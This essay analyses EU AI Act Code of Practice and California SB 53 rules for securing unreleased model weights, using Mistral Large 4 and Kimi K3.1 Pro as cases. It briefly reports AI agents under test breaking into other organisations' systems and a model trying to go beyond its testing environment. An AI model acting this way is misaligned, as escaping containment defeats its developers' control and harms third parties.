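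The Code calls for independent validation only "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a company that trusts its own security team may conclude that it needs no outside reviewer. Large laboratories are most likely to reach that conclusion.

### Room to substitute and to stage

Signatories must meet each objective in Appendix 4, but they can replace the method listed for it, for instance because of how their organisation or computer systems work, if the replacement achieves the same objective. For example, a developer that trains in a rented data centre has no right to search the building for hidden devices, but it could rely on the cloud company's own inspections and an independent audit of them if the result is equivalent.

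Samwald and colleagues encourage such departures in the chapter's recitals, where signatories recognise that cheaper methods with equal or better results advance the state of the art and deserve wider use. Signatories must still justify each substitute to the AI Office.

Signatories may also phase in the controls as a model's capabilities grow. Weights from early in a training run are close to useless, so a developer could protect them with general security measures alone, but the full set of controls should be in place by the final checkpoints. The Code sets no timetable and does not specify the capability level at which each control is required. The Security Goal still applies in the meantime, so a signatory that postponed encryption would have to explain why ten professionals with EUR 1 million could not exploit the delay.

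An open-weight developer that phases in security controls has only until launch to do so, and the weights are most worth stealing in the weeks just before it. A developer that added its strictest controls last would get little use out of them. Those controls also take time to build, so it makes sense to set them up once and reuse them for the next model.

### What the AI Office learns about security

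Signatories describe their security to the AI Office in two documents. One, the Safety and Security Framework, covers the company's general approach and needs only a high-level description of its measures. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote an example framework based on both the Code and SB 53. It reads the Code as requiring signatories to explain how they will meet each of commitments 2 to 6, which include security. A company subject to both the Code and SB 53 could use one document for both.

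The Model Report covers an individual model and goes into detail. Its security part has to contain:

- the Security Goal;
- all the security measures the signatory has put in place;
- an explanation of how they meet the goal, including how far they follow international standards or guidance such as RAND's study;
- a justification for every substitute method.

The signatory also describes any new or materially updated security measures it plans to introduce for future versions and more advanced models. It attaches any available reports by outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail in the Model Report, but this does not reduce the security controls they must apply.

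The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove anything that would weaken their security or reveal commercial secrets. Compared with SB 53, the Code therefore lets the regulator learn far more and outsiders learn less.

The reporting deadline suits closed models better than open ones. The Model Report is due by the time the signatory places the model on the market. If the company publishes the weights on launch day, the AI Office may not receive the detailed account of how it protected them until that day. With the AI Office's consent, the company can submit the report up to 15 business days later, and the interim report due in the meantime does not have to include the security section. The AI Office could then receive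 the security details three weeks after the weights became public.

The AI Office receives the Framework sooner. A signatory must approve its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model with systemic risk and at least two weeks before launch, then submit it within five business days. If the notification comes during training, the AI Office could have the general description months before launch, but it would have to ask for anything more specific.

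### Mistral's framework

Among the signatories, these rules matter most for Mistral because it is an open-weight developer that probably trains models with systemic risk. By signing, it committed to writing a framework and a Security Goal for such models. It does not appear to have published a framework by the end of 2025. By then, about a dozen companies, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, had released policies on the risks of their most advanced models.

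This does not show that Mistral lacks one. Under the Code, signatories send the full document to the AI Office and largely decide for themselves whether to publish it. Mistral also has until August 2027 to bring its earlier models into compliance. SB 53 would require a public description, but it probably doesn't cover Mistral.

As a result, people outside the company and the AI Office cannot tell which attackers Mistral plans for, whether it keeps a registry of copies, or what it requires of customers who receive weights early. Mistral's best-known public statement about an unreleased model is still Arthur Mensch's post about Miqu, from a year and a half before the Code existed. The European Commission reports that signatories have set up a task force, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently, so Mistral can discuss the practical questions with them in private.

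### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can fine a provider for inadequate security up to EUR 15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report from the German news agency dpa. The maximum is EUR 15 million for companies with turnover below EUR 500 million, probably including Mistral, and more than $3 billion for Meta, whose revenue is above $100 billion. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

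Accounts differ on when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, gives 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because 29 August was a Saturday.

One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after launch, and the other concerned copyright and summaries of training data. According to Mondaq, the first set focused on how providers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks. Appendix 4 covers the same kinds of threat through limits on access to data centres, checks on staff and sandboxes for models.

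It is not entirely clear whether a provider may decline to answer. Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled its requests "Simple request for information". In the Act's separate procedure for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a false or misleading reply. But Rhein-Zeitung describes the AI Office's requests as binding, and Mondaq calls such requests legally binding in general. Refusing would be unwise for a provider of a model with systemic risk, because the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient.

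An evaluation would be a poor test of weight security, though. Experts can learn how a model behaves by sending it questions, but not whether the developer's registry is complete or who holds the encryption keys. To find that out, the AI Office needs documents, reports from outside reviewers, or accounts from people who know. It has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. An engineer who saw weights on an unregistered server could use the whistleblower tool.

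Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* noted that the requests came a few weeks after several summer incidents at large laboratories, in which AI agents under test broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that relays a Euronews report of 14 October.

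Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to those incidents. The difficulty is probably that the agents escaped during testing, while the Act mainly covers models on the market. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, holds that the rules cover a model's whole lifecycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). If her view prevails, the Commission will also have a stronger case that the Act covers weights a developer has not yet published. Otherwise, a company could argue that the Act does not govern the security of a model in training until launch. That would leave Article 55(1)(d) very little to protect in an open-weight model, whose weights become public at launch.

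On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. Arab48 stressed that a request does not establish a violation. The Commission has not disclosed what the companies told it about their weights, and is unlikely to, because confidentiality rules protect their answers.

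## When do weights stop counting as unreleased?

A signatory of the Code has to secure a model's weights until anyone can download them or the signatory has securely deleted them. SB 53 covers "unreleased" weights without defining the word. The word most plausibly means weights that the public cannot download, which would put California's end point close to the EU's. But a developer could argue that its weights count as released as soon as it offers the model to customers in any form. If it opens a preview before publishing the weights, the two readings can put the end of the duty weeks apart.

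### What ends the duty under the Code

The security commitment applies to a model "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted", in the wording of Samwald and colleagues. Launching the model through an app or an API doesn't end the duty, so a company that never publishes the weights has to guard them for as long as it keeps them. Publishing the weights ends the duty whatever the licence, even if it forbids commercial use.

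Secure deletion takes more than an ordinary delete command, which usually removes a file's entry from the disk's index and leaves the data in place until something overwrites it. A developer that has always kept the weights encrypted can destroy the keys instead. Either method has to cover every copy, including backups and copies held by partner companies.

The AI Act itself has no such end point. Article 55 requires adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure and does not mention publication. The difference could matter if, after a launch, an intruder replaced the files on the developer's download page with altered ones, giving a backdoor to everyone who downloaded them from then on. The Code's security commitment and SB 53's clause would no longer apply to those weights. The Commission could still try to rely on Article 55, although a page on Hugging Face is hardly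 the developer's own infrastructure.

### What "unreleased" could mean in SB 53

Weights could stop counting as unreleased when the public can download them (the download reading) or when the developer deploys the model (the deployment reading). Under the California Legislature's definition, a developer "deploys" a frontier model when it lets an outside party use, alter or copy the model or combine it with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Opening an API is deployment, so on the deployment reading a closed model's weights would stop being "unreleased" on the day its API opened to customers.

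The deployment reading has some support in the act's text. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, and the report must give the model's "release date". For a model that customers can use only through an API, that date almost certainly means the day of deployment. If "release" means the same thing throughout the act, an unreleased model is one the developer has not deployed.

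However, the report gives the release date of a model, while the security clause concerns unreleased weights. Closed developers routinely release a model without releasing its weights. OpenAI seems to have used "unreleased" in this sense in 2023, when it spoke of "proprietary and unreleased" models that outsiders could already reach through its API. The legislature could also have used "deploy", a defined term that appears three items earlier in the same list, where developers must describe how they review risks when deciding whether to deploy a model. Courts usually presume that different words in the same list have different meanings.

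The act's purpose also favours the download reading. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers storing a frontier model as well as deploying it, and stolen weights are no less dangerous after launch than before. On the deployment reading, the developer of a closed model would have to describe how it guards the weights in the months before launch, but not afterwards, when the model may stay in service for a year or more and more criminals know about it. The act requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and this gap seems to serve none of them.

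The download reading is therefore better, but a developer need not wait for a court to confirm it. It can define unreleased weights in its own framework, for instance as those it has not made available for public download, and that definition binds the developer because it must comply with its framework. A developer could choose a narrower definition, but the Attorney General might then say that the framework fails to cover a subject the act lists.

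### A release, day by day

Suppose a developer is a large frontier developer under SB 53 and has also signed the Code. It has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and announced that it will publish the safety-trained version. No stronger open model exists. The developer holds the safety-trained version, the raw model, a test version without refusals, a 4-bit copy and several dozen checkpoints. The table shows how the two readings of SB 53 differ over the ten weeks before publication.

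| Day | Event | Can the public download the weights? | Has the developer deployed the model under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Training ends | No | No |
| 7 | Outside evaluators get access | No | No |
| 35 | Hosting and chip partners receive the files | No | Arguably |
| 42 | An early customer installs a copy on its own servers | No | Yes, unless the customer is mainly testing it |
| 49 | A preview opens through an interface | No | Yes |
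| 70 | The developer publishes the weights | Yes | Yes |

On day 0 both rules apply in full, and the announcement changes neither. The Code covers every version, and its full set of controls should be in place by now. Under SB 53 the developer must do whatever it promised in its framework. It makes sense for the developer to delete the checkpoints it won't need at this point, because the Code's duty for each file ends when that file is deleted.

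The evaluators arrive on day 7. The Code requires signatories to use qualified outside evaluators in most cases. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, so their work runs to day 35. Where appropriate, evaluators get the model version with the fewest safety measures. They may also need access to the model's internal signals, such as gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect the output. Samwald and colleagues recognise that this level of access can endanger the weights and tell signatories to secure the evaluations against that risk.

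The evaluators do not have to receive the files, since they can work on the developer's premises, on hardware it supplies, or through a specially opened API. The Code's background checks apply to any of their staff who could read the unreleased weights, because the passage on evaluator access expressly keeps that requirement. The evaluators must also have suitable information security of their own. Under SB 53, giving a third party access mainly for evaluation is not deployment, so the weights remain unreleased on either reading. The framework must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks, and that description is a natural place to explain how it protects the weights during those assessments.

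By day 35 the hosting site needs to prepare its servers, and a chip maker wants its software to run the model well at launch. The Code still applies to every copy, wherever it is. The developer must list the partners' machines in its registry. It probably can't install its own copying alerts on them, so it would need contracts requiring the partners to run equivalent controls, and it would have to justify the substitution to the AI Office.

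The developer could also avoid sending readable files. A hosting company can store an encrypted copy for weeks and receive the key on launch day. A chip maker can measure speed on a dummy model of the same shape filled with random numbers. It needs the real weights only to check accuracy, and its engineers could do that on the developer's machines.

Under SB 53, a chip maker that adapts its software to the model is combining the two, which is one of the ways to "deploy" it. Preparing for a launch is neither evaluation nor, in the usual sense, development. Read literally, the act therefore makes the transparency report due five weeks before publication. Most developers would answer that a contractor working on the launch for them is not receiving the model for its own use, which is reasonable, but the definition has no exception for that.

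The early customer on day 42 uses the model in its business, so the developer has now deployed it and must have published the transparency report. If the customer is in the EU, the developer has probably also placed the model on the EU market, since the AI Act counts commercial supply to a single customer. The AI Office is then entitled to the Model Report, four weeks before the weights are public. The Code still requires the customer's copy, the kind from which Miqu leaked, to be secure because supplying one customer does not make the weights public.

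Day 42 is also a strong argument against the deployment reading, under which the developer's duty to describe its security would lapse just as a copy moved to a company whose staff the developer does not control.

The preview on day 49 runs on the developer's servers, and nobody can download the weights. Under the Code, the developer must now protect software that outsiders can send requests to, which is where output limits and code reviews matter most. On the download reading, SB 53's clause also still applies, as it would for a closed model that never went beyond a preview.

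On day 70 the hosting site switches the page from private to public. The Code's security duty then ends for the published files, including the copies held by the partners and the customer. The developer still has reporting to do. In its Model Report, it explained why the risks of a model on its own servers were acceptable, perhaps relying on filters that screened requests. Nobody can impose those filters on a downloaded copy, so the explanation probably no longer holds. If the developer has also changed the model since the preview, it must finish updating the report before releasing the changed version. SB 53 requires a new transparency report only if the published model is a substantially modified version.

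The raw model, the test version and any remaining checkpoints are as unreleased on day 71 as they were on day 0.

### Versions the developer keeps

The Code can be read differently on this point. The commitment lasts until the parameters of "a model" are public, and the glossary says a model may have many versions. A developer could claim that once it has published one version, the model's parameters are public and the duty ends for every version.

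That argument is weak because the commitment generally covers all the versions that together create the risk. If that rule were applied strictly, the duty would last until every version was public, and developers would have to guard files that anyone can download. It makes sense to treat each version separately, and the glossary allows this by defining the word as the relevant version, as the context requires.

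The test version without refusals is the most important one to keep secure, although it may be worth less to a thief once the developer publishes the version with refusals. Anyone with the published version can try to remove its refusals, and past experiments suggest this can be done cheaply. Stealing the test version would still save them that work, and it might perform better because the developer made it with more data and skill.

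The Code also calls for developers to give independent evaluators access after launch to the model version with the fewest safety measures, unless the model is no riskier than an earlier one that the developer has shown to be safe. Security may be stricter for this version than for the ones on the market. A developer that keeps it therefore has to protect it while letting outsiders use it, possibly for as long as the model is on the market.

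Under SB 53, how much of a test version counts as unreleased depends on how the developer built it. If the developer retrained the whole model, nearly all its weights differ slightly from the published ones and are unreleased. If the developer used LoRA, the test version is the published weights plus a small separate file, and only that file is unreleased.

A raw model that the developer never publishes stays under the Code until the developer deletes it, and stays "unreleased" in California indefinitely. Developers have reason to keep it because they can build new versions from it. Nobody can recover its exact weights from the published safety-trained version. The developer can end the duty by publishing the raw model too. Mistral lists 2 December 2025 as the release date for both the base and instruct versions of its Large 3.0 model.

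Compressed copies are harder to classify, because the glossary does not say whether rounding the weights makes a new version. If the developer publishes the full-precision weights, anyone can round them, so guarding an unpublished 4-bit copy would be pointless. The Code also exempts such a copy, because it exempts any model less capable than one already available for download and treats a single version as a model for this comparison.

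If the developer publishes only the compressed copy, a thief who steals the original gets a somewhat more accurate model than the public one. Mistral published two checkpoints of its Small 4 model, one with most numbers at 8 bits and one at 4, and warns that the 4-bit one performs worse on long texts. A full-precision original that outperforms its published copy is therefore still covered by the Code, and it is also still unreleased under SB 53. SB 53 has no exemption for weaker models, but a court would be unlikely to care about an unpublished 4-bit copy of a model that is already public in full.

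### Gated releases and accidental uploads

Giving the weights to thousands of approved researchers, as Meta did on a smaller or unknown scale with LLaMA, does not make them "publicly available for download" in the ordinary sense. The Code's duty therefore still applies to every copy, which is close to unworkable. The developer would need a registry of machines at hundreds of universities and some way to detect copying on each one. The background checks cover only the developer's own employees and contractors, so they would not cover most of the researchers. The obvious alternative is to let researchers study the model's internals on the developer's servers without taking the files away.

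Some download pages require people to accept a licence and leave an email address, then approve everyone automatically. Weights behind such a page are effectively public. A fair test is whether the developer decides on each application and rejects some, but the Code does not set a test, and a company that approves 98% of applicants could argue that its weights are released or that they are unreleased.

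In California the gated release is the hardest case for the download reading. The stronger argument seems to be that the weights still count as unreleased, because the developer is trying to keep the files from most people, and a clause about unauthorised transfer only makes sense while some transfers are unauthorised. But people do call this a "release", as Meta did when it wrote of "publicly releasing" LLaMA, and the developer has deployed the model by supplying it for use. The word "unreleased" is a poor guide here, and a developer planning a gated release should say in its framework what it will require of recipients.

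An accidental upload raises the question of whether publication can be undone. Suppose an employee makes the wrong folder public and a colleague notices an hour later. Read literally, the Code's duty ended as soon as the parameters became publicly available, and nothing in the text restarts it. But the Code includes accidental leakage among the insider threats that signatories must guard against, and it would be strange if an hour-long leak ended the duty to prevent such leaks. Samwald and colleagues also tell signatories to interpret the commitments by their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

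Whether there is anything left to protect depends on who got the files. At 220 megabytes per second, the speed Shawn Presser reported when he downloaded LLaMA, someone could copy about 790 gigabytes in the hour before the page came down. They could finish copying a 140-gigabyte model in 11 minutes, but would get less than half of a two-terabyte one. The hosting site's logs may show whether anyone completed the download. If nobody did, the developer should treat the weights as unreleased under both rules. If a full copy turns up on a public site, the case becomes a leak.

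### Whether a leak ends the Code's duty

The Code does not specify who has to make the parameters public for the duty to end. If a thief posts them as a torrent, they are available for download, which seems to meet the literal condition.

The sentence just before it supports this reading, because it exempts a model that is weaker than any model whose parameters "are publicly available for download", regardless of how they got there. So when a strong model leaks, other signatories may no longer have to guard their weaker ones. It would be odd if only the company whose model had leaked still had to encrypt files that everyone else could download, and doing so would protect nobody.

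One argument against this reading is that the same phrase elsewhere in the Code describes a decision by the signatory. One of the Code's example safety measures is to stage access by not making the parameters publicly available for download at first, and it mentions publishing them as one way for a signatory to give evaluators access. Another argument is that the commitment is also meant to keep the risks from unauthorised releases and theft acceptable, and a developer that failed to do so should not escape its obligations as a result.

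That last point is weaker than it first appears, because the developer has already lost what it was guarding and the Commission could still fine it for earlier bad security. But leaks are often partial or uncertain. A copy for sale on a criminal forum is not publicly available, and a torrent may have too few people sharing it for anyone to finish the download. If a leak ended the duty automatically, a company could relax its security because of a rumour.

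The duty is best read as ending only for the leaked files, once they are plainly available to anyone and likely to remain so. All other versions stay covered. Had the Code applied to Miqu in 2024, Mistral could have stopped guarding the compressed copy on Hugging Face, but not the full-precision original.

The AI Office could settle the question by issuing guidance on the AI Act, because the Code is to be read in accordance with any such guidance. The question matters less in California. A company whose weights leak does not normally call the leak a release, so the weights might remain "unreleased" indefinitely, but the developer need only keep the promises in its framework and can amend them within the year.

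### Mistral Large 4

Mistral's largest model went through most of these stages in October 2026. The company opened a preview on 6 October and said it would publish the weights on 27 October, according to Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra*. The preview ran in Mistral's own European data centres, and customers used it through an API. The model has about a trillion weights, which take up roughly two terabytes at 16 bits each.

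The weights came out on Thursday 29 October, two days after the reported date. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* says that Mistral's announcement had promised them by the end of the month, so by that account the company met its deadline. Before the release, Mistral continued to train the model with reinforcement learning. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* reports that testing by governments and corporate users also helped to improve it. According to Mistral's own figures, reported in Le Café du Geek's *Mistral Large 4 dévoile ses poids* (2026), the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which measures how well a model works in a command line, rose from 28% in the preview to 41%.

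The Code's security duty probably applied to Mistral's Large 4, and SB 53 probably did not. Mistral has signed the Code, but news.at found nothing in the company's documents on whether Large 4 counts as a model with systemic risk. Clubic reports that Mistral used about 4,000 NVIDIA Grace Blackwell chips for two months. If each ran at 40% of a top speed of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, the total was about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of California's. If Clubic's figure counts units with two processors each, the total doubles but is still below California's threshold.

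If the duty applied, it covered the weights throughout the preview and ended for the published version on 29 October. The Model Report was due on 6 October, when customers could first use the model. With the AI Office's consent, Mistral could have sent it up to 15 business days later, by 27 October. Because the published version differed from the preview, Mistral would also have had to finish an updated report before 29 October. It has not disclosed when it sent either report.

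Under SB 53, when the duty ends depends on how "unreleased" is read. If the act had covered Mistral, the deployment reading would have ended the duty on 6 October, 23 days before anyone outside the company could download the files. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reported that the company was still changing the weights at that point and planned to give cybersecurity experts and government authorities a version with fewer safety restrictions. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment and that the company had prevented it. He did not say whether the model had tried to obtain its own weights, which the Code would treat as an insider threat.

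Mistral still has versions to guard. The weights behind the 6 October preview are unpublished, but the Code probably exempts them because, by Mistral's figures, they are weaker than the public ones. Two other versions could exceed the public model in the abilities that Mistral chose to hold back, in which case the exemption would not apply. One is the version with fewer restrictions that outsiders tested. The other is a variant for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a client's systems to find weaknesses. KultureGeek's *Mistral Large 4 devient téléchargeable, avec une licence encadrant les hébergeurs* reports that Mistral reserves this variant for selected partners who accept checks and contractual commitments.

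Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the French telecoms company Orange, has early access to the penetration-testing variant. It is unclear whether Orange holds the files or uses the variant on Mistral's servers. Orange's security chief, Hugues Foulon, said the variant operates under his experts' control, which could mean either. If Orange holds a copy, Mistral is relying on a customer to keep an unreleased model secure, as it did with Miqu. This time, Mistral has probably also promised the AI Office to account for every copy.

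## Is a model exempt when a stronger one is already open?

Under the Code, a signatory does not have to secure a model's weights if anyone can already download a more capable model, but SB 53 has no such exemption. The Code's duty therefore falls mainly on developers of the strongest closed models and on whichever open-weight developer is about to release the most capable open model.

### The rule and its reasoning

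In one sentence of Commitment 6, Samwald and colleagues exempt a model if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose parameters are publicly available for download. They do not explain the exemption, but the reasoning can be inferred from the purpose of Commitment 6, which is to keep the risks from theft and leaks acceptable. Someone who steals a model weaker than one on Hugging Face can do little that they could not have done with the free one. The developer may lose a trade secret, but the Code addresses risks to the public.

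The Security Goal and all 25 security objectives do not apply to an exempt model, but the signatory still has to assess the model's risks and send the AI Office a Model Report. Article 55 of the AI Act also still applies, and it has no matching exemption. A company that left an exempt model on an open server would therefore be taking a legal risk, although the Commission would find it awkward to penalise a signatory for relying on a code that the Commission had approved.

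### One version against one version

The Code's glossary treats "model" in this comparison as a single model version, so a developer can't exempt a whole family of versions at once. For example, its safety-trained version might be exempt because it is weaker than an open rival, while its test version without refusals is stronger than that rival and still covered.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI removed cybersecurity data from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The published version solves 81% of the problems in xdev-bench-hard, Moonshot's internal hacking test, and the unrestricted version solves 90.5%. If Moonshot had signed the Code, publishing the weaker version would not have exempted the stronger one.

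The exemption also requires a single published version to be better than the unreleased one. Suppose one open model beats an unreleased model in biology and another beats it in hacking, but the unreleased model beats the first in hacking and the second in biology. The unreleased model is not exempt, even though a thief could download both open models and would gain little by stealing it.

The glossary also complicates the exemption by defining "model" as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Under a literal reading, the published model must belong to that class too, so a strong open model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations might not count. The drafters could have included such models explicitly, as they did when they defined "similar model" to cover those "with or without systemic risk". The literal reading makes little sense here, because a model's legal class has no effect on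 what a thief can download. But a signatory relying on an open model trained with so little compute would have to argue that the exemption applies.

### What "inferior" means

The Code doesn't define "inferior" or specify a test for it. A model might qualify if its overall score is lower than the open model's, or only if it is worse at everything. Hardly any model would meet the stricter condition, since even a weak one may be better at some narrow task, such as writing Finnish. Comparing overall scores is too lenient, because it could exempt a mediocre model that is excellent at hacking.

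The exemption is best read as a comparison of the capabilities that create systemic risk, because the Code's purpose is to reduce that risk. Signatories must always consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. On this reading, they can claim the exemption only if a single open model is more capable than theirs in all four areas.

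The Code compares models more carefully when it lets signatories skip some risk-assessment work for a "similarly safe or safer model". Such a model must not score higher than a reference model on any relevant benchmark, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The signatory must know of no other difference that would raise the risk, allow a safety margin for measurement error, and justify the comparison in its Model Report. The security exemption has none of these conditions. A signatory could apply them to the exemption too, except that equal scores would no longer be enough, because a model that ties with the best open one is not inferior to it.

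No outside body has to confirm in advance that a signatory's model is exempt. The Model Report must describe the security measures in place, but its required contents don't include the reason a model has none. Signatories must keep track of their key decisions on reducing risk and show them to the AI Office on request, which presumably includes a decision to claim the exemption. A careful developer would put the comparison with the open model in the Model Report anyway.

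Every model starts training weaker than the best open one, so the security duty in effect begins when a checkpoint overtakes that open model. Signatories already have to run quick evaluations at intervals during development, and they could make the comparison then. They would need to fine-tune the checkpoint a little first, because a raw model, like the base LLaMA, can score well below its real ability.

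### Mistral Large 4 in October 2026

Mistral Large 4 was probably trained with enough computing power to fall under the Code, but stronger open models already existed. Models are usually compared on the Intelligence Index, a single score that the company Artificial Analysis calculates from its own tests. The preview of Large 4 scored 38 in October 2026. In September, Xiaomi had claimed a score of 46.3 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, whose weights it had published.

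The two scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of the index. They most likely both come from version 4.3, because they date from between its appearance on 7 September (Artificial Analysis, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*) and the announcement of version 5 on 27 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The preview was about eight points behind on that scale.

Version 5 uses harder tests, so scores are much lower. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, a page comparing the company's models, lists 25 for the preview and 26 for the finished Large 4, apparently on the new scale. The best open models with published weights on 27 October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, so the preview is still behind by about the same margin as on the old scale. But anyone who compared its old score of 38 with the new 32 would conclude that it was ahead of every published model and that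 Mistral had to guard it.

Other tests make the finished model look closer to its open rivals. Mistral reports that the finished Large 4 scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduces Moonshot's results for the same test, which give DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 42.3% and GLM-5.3 41.8%. A gap of about one point between results from different companies doesn't show which model is better. Artificial Analysis ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first on this test, while Moonshot's own results put Claude Opus 5.5 slightly ahead of Kimi.

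A model's score also depends on how much effort it spends on each task. With the same weights, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on version 5 at a low effort setting and 58 at the highest. A thief could choose the highest setting, so a fair comparison has to use the setting where each model scores best.

### Why one index cannot settle it

Version 5 of the index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists no test dedicated to hacking or weapons, although the coding and science scores give some indication of ability in those areas. The table shows the overall scores beside results from Moonshot's hacking test.

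| Model version | Index, version 5 | Moonshot's hacking test | Weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, published | 46 | 81.0% | Since 4 November |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unrestricted | No score | 90.5% | No |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | 85.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 | 32 | 57.1% | Yes |
| Mistral Large 4 | 26 | No score | Since 29 October |

DeepSeek's model is 14 points behind the published Kimi on the index but ahead of it on the hacking test. If a signatory held an unreleased model like DeepSeek's, it would be exempt under the index but not under the hacking test. GLM-5.3 has the same overall score as DeepSeek's model but does far worse at hacking. The hacking results come from a single test that Moonshot designed and ran, so they are weak evidence about which model is better at hacking, but they do show that models with the same overall score can differ greatly in a particular skill.

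Without a hacking score for Large 4, nobody outside Mistral can say whether the exemption applied. The safety-trained version probably qualified, since it trailed on the index. The case for exempting the variant that Mistral built for penetration testing is weaker, because that variant is designed to hack.

User votes are an even less reliable basis for the decision. On Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers, Kimi K3 had 1,488 points in mid-October, MiMo-V2.6-Pro 1,480 and GLM-5.3 1,478, according to IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The margins of error were five to nine points, so the three were practically tied.

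### What happens when the leader publishes

The exemption does not help the strongest open-weight developer. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API from 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that they are on Hugging Face. Before 4 November, no published model came close to K3.1 Pro on the index. If the Code had covered Moonshot, the company would have had to protect the weights from the point in training when the model overtook the published ones until 4 November.

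Publication then raised the exemption threshold for every other developer from 32 to 46. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller closed model from Anthropic, scores 36, so on the index alone it went from covered to exempt that day. Anthropic has signed the Code and has never planned to publish Haiku's weights. A Chinese company that has not signed the Code may therefore have ended part of Anthropic's duty under it. Anthropic will no doubt keep guarding the weights for commercial reasons.

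The gap between open and closed models determines how many developers still have the duty. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon followed with 50, all above Kimi's 46. By this measure, at least three signatories still have models to secure. Most of the others probably have none, unless they are training something much stronger than they have released.

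That is close to what the drafters intended. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they said they wrote the chapter for a small number of providers, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to narrow the class of models with systemic risk. The exemption already partly does this for weight security, since many of those models will be weaker than the best open one.

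The size of the gap depends heavily on the tests used. *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, April 2026) put the best open models six points behind the leader. The gap was three points on version 4.3 of the index and 12 on version 5, which draws 60% of its weight from tests with private questions or answers. Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, so the older versions may have overrated open models. A signatory that compared its model with open ones only on public tests might therefore claim the exemption too easily.

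PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that the gap narrowed in the week of the Kimi release. This is compatible with the wider gap on version 5, because the leader's margin over the best published weights fell from 26 points to 12 when Moonshot published Kimi. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* puts a newer closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, at 65, so the gap may have grown again.

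Time is a more useful measure of the gap, because it shows how long a closed model stays covered. Özcan and colleagues report a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If that still held, a new closed model would lose its protection under the Code within about two years. The timing would depend on the task where open models took longest to catch up, since an open model would have to match the closed one in every area that matters for systemic risk.

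### No equivalent in California

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer's duty covers all its frontier models, even if a far better model is free to download.

One exclusion in the act looks similar. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from information a model provides if substantially similar information is publicly accessible "from a source other than a foundation model". For example, a developer need not treat a chatbot repeating a passage from a chemistry textbook as a catastrophic risk.

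This does not exempt weaker models. It concerns the information in a model's answers, while a stolen model can also write code and carry out attacks. It also rules out the Code's comparison, because a downloadable language model is itself a foundation model. A California developer therefore could not rely on the same answer being available from Kimi.

A developer could still write its own exemption into its framework, because SB 53 sets no minimum standard. It might state that it applies only basic protection to models weaker than the best open one, but it would then have to keep to that, so it should word the exemption carefully. METR's example framework, *safety security framework aug 2025* (2025), applies its security measures to models "not inferior to those of at least one open-weight model". METR presumably meant to restate the Code's rule, but the phrase literally covers any model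 that matches even the weakest open one, which is nearly every model. A company that copied the sentence could be held to it in California.

### Objections to the exemption

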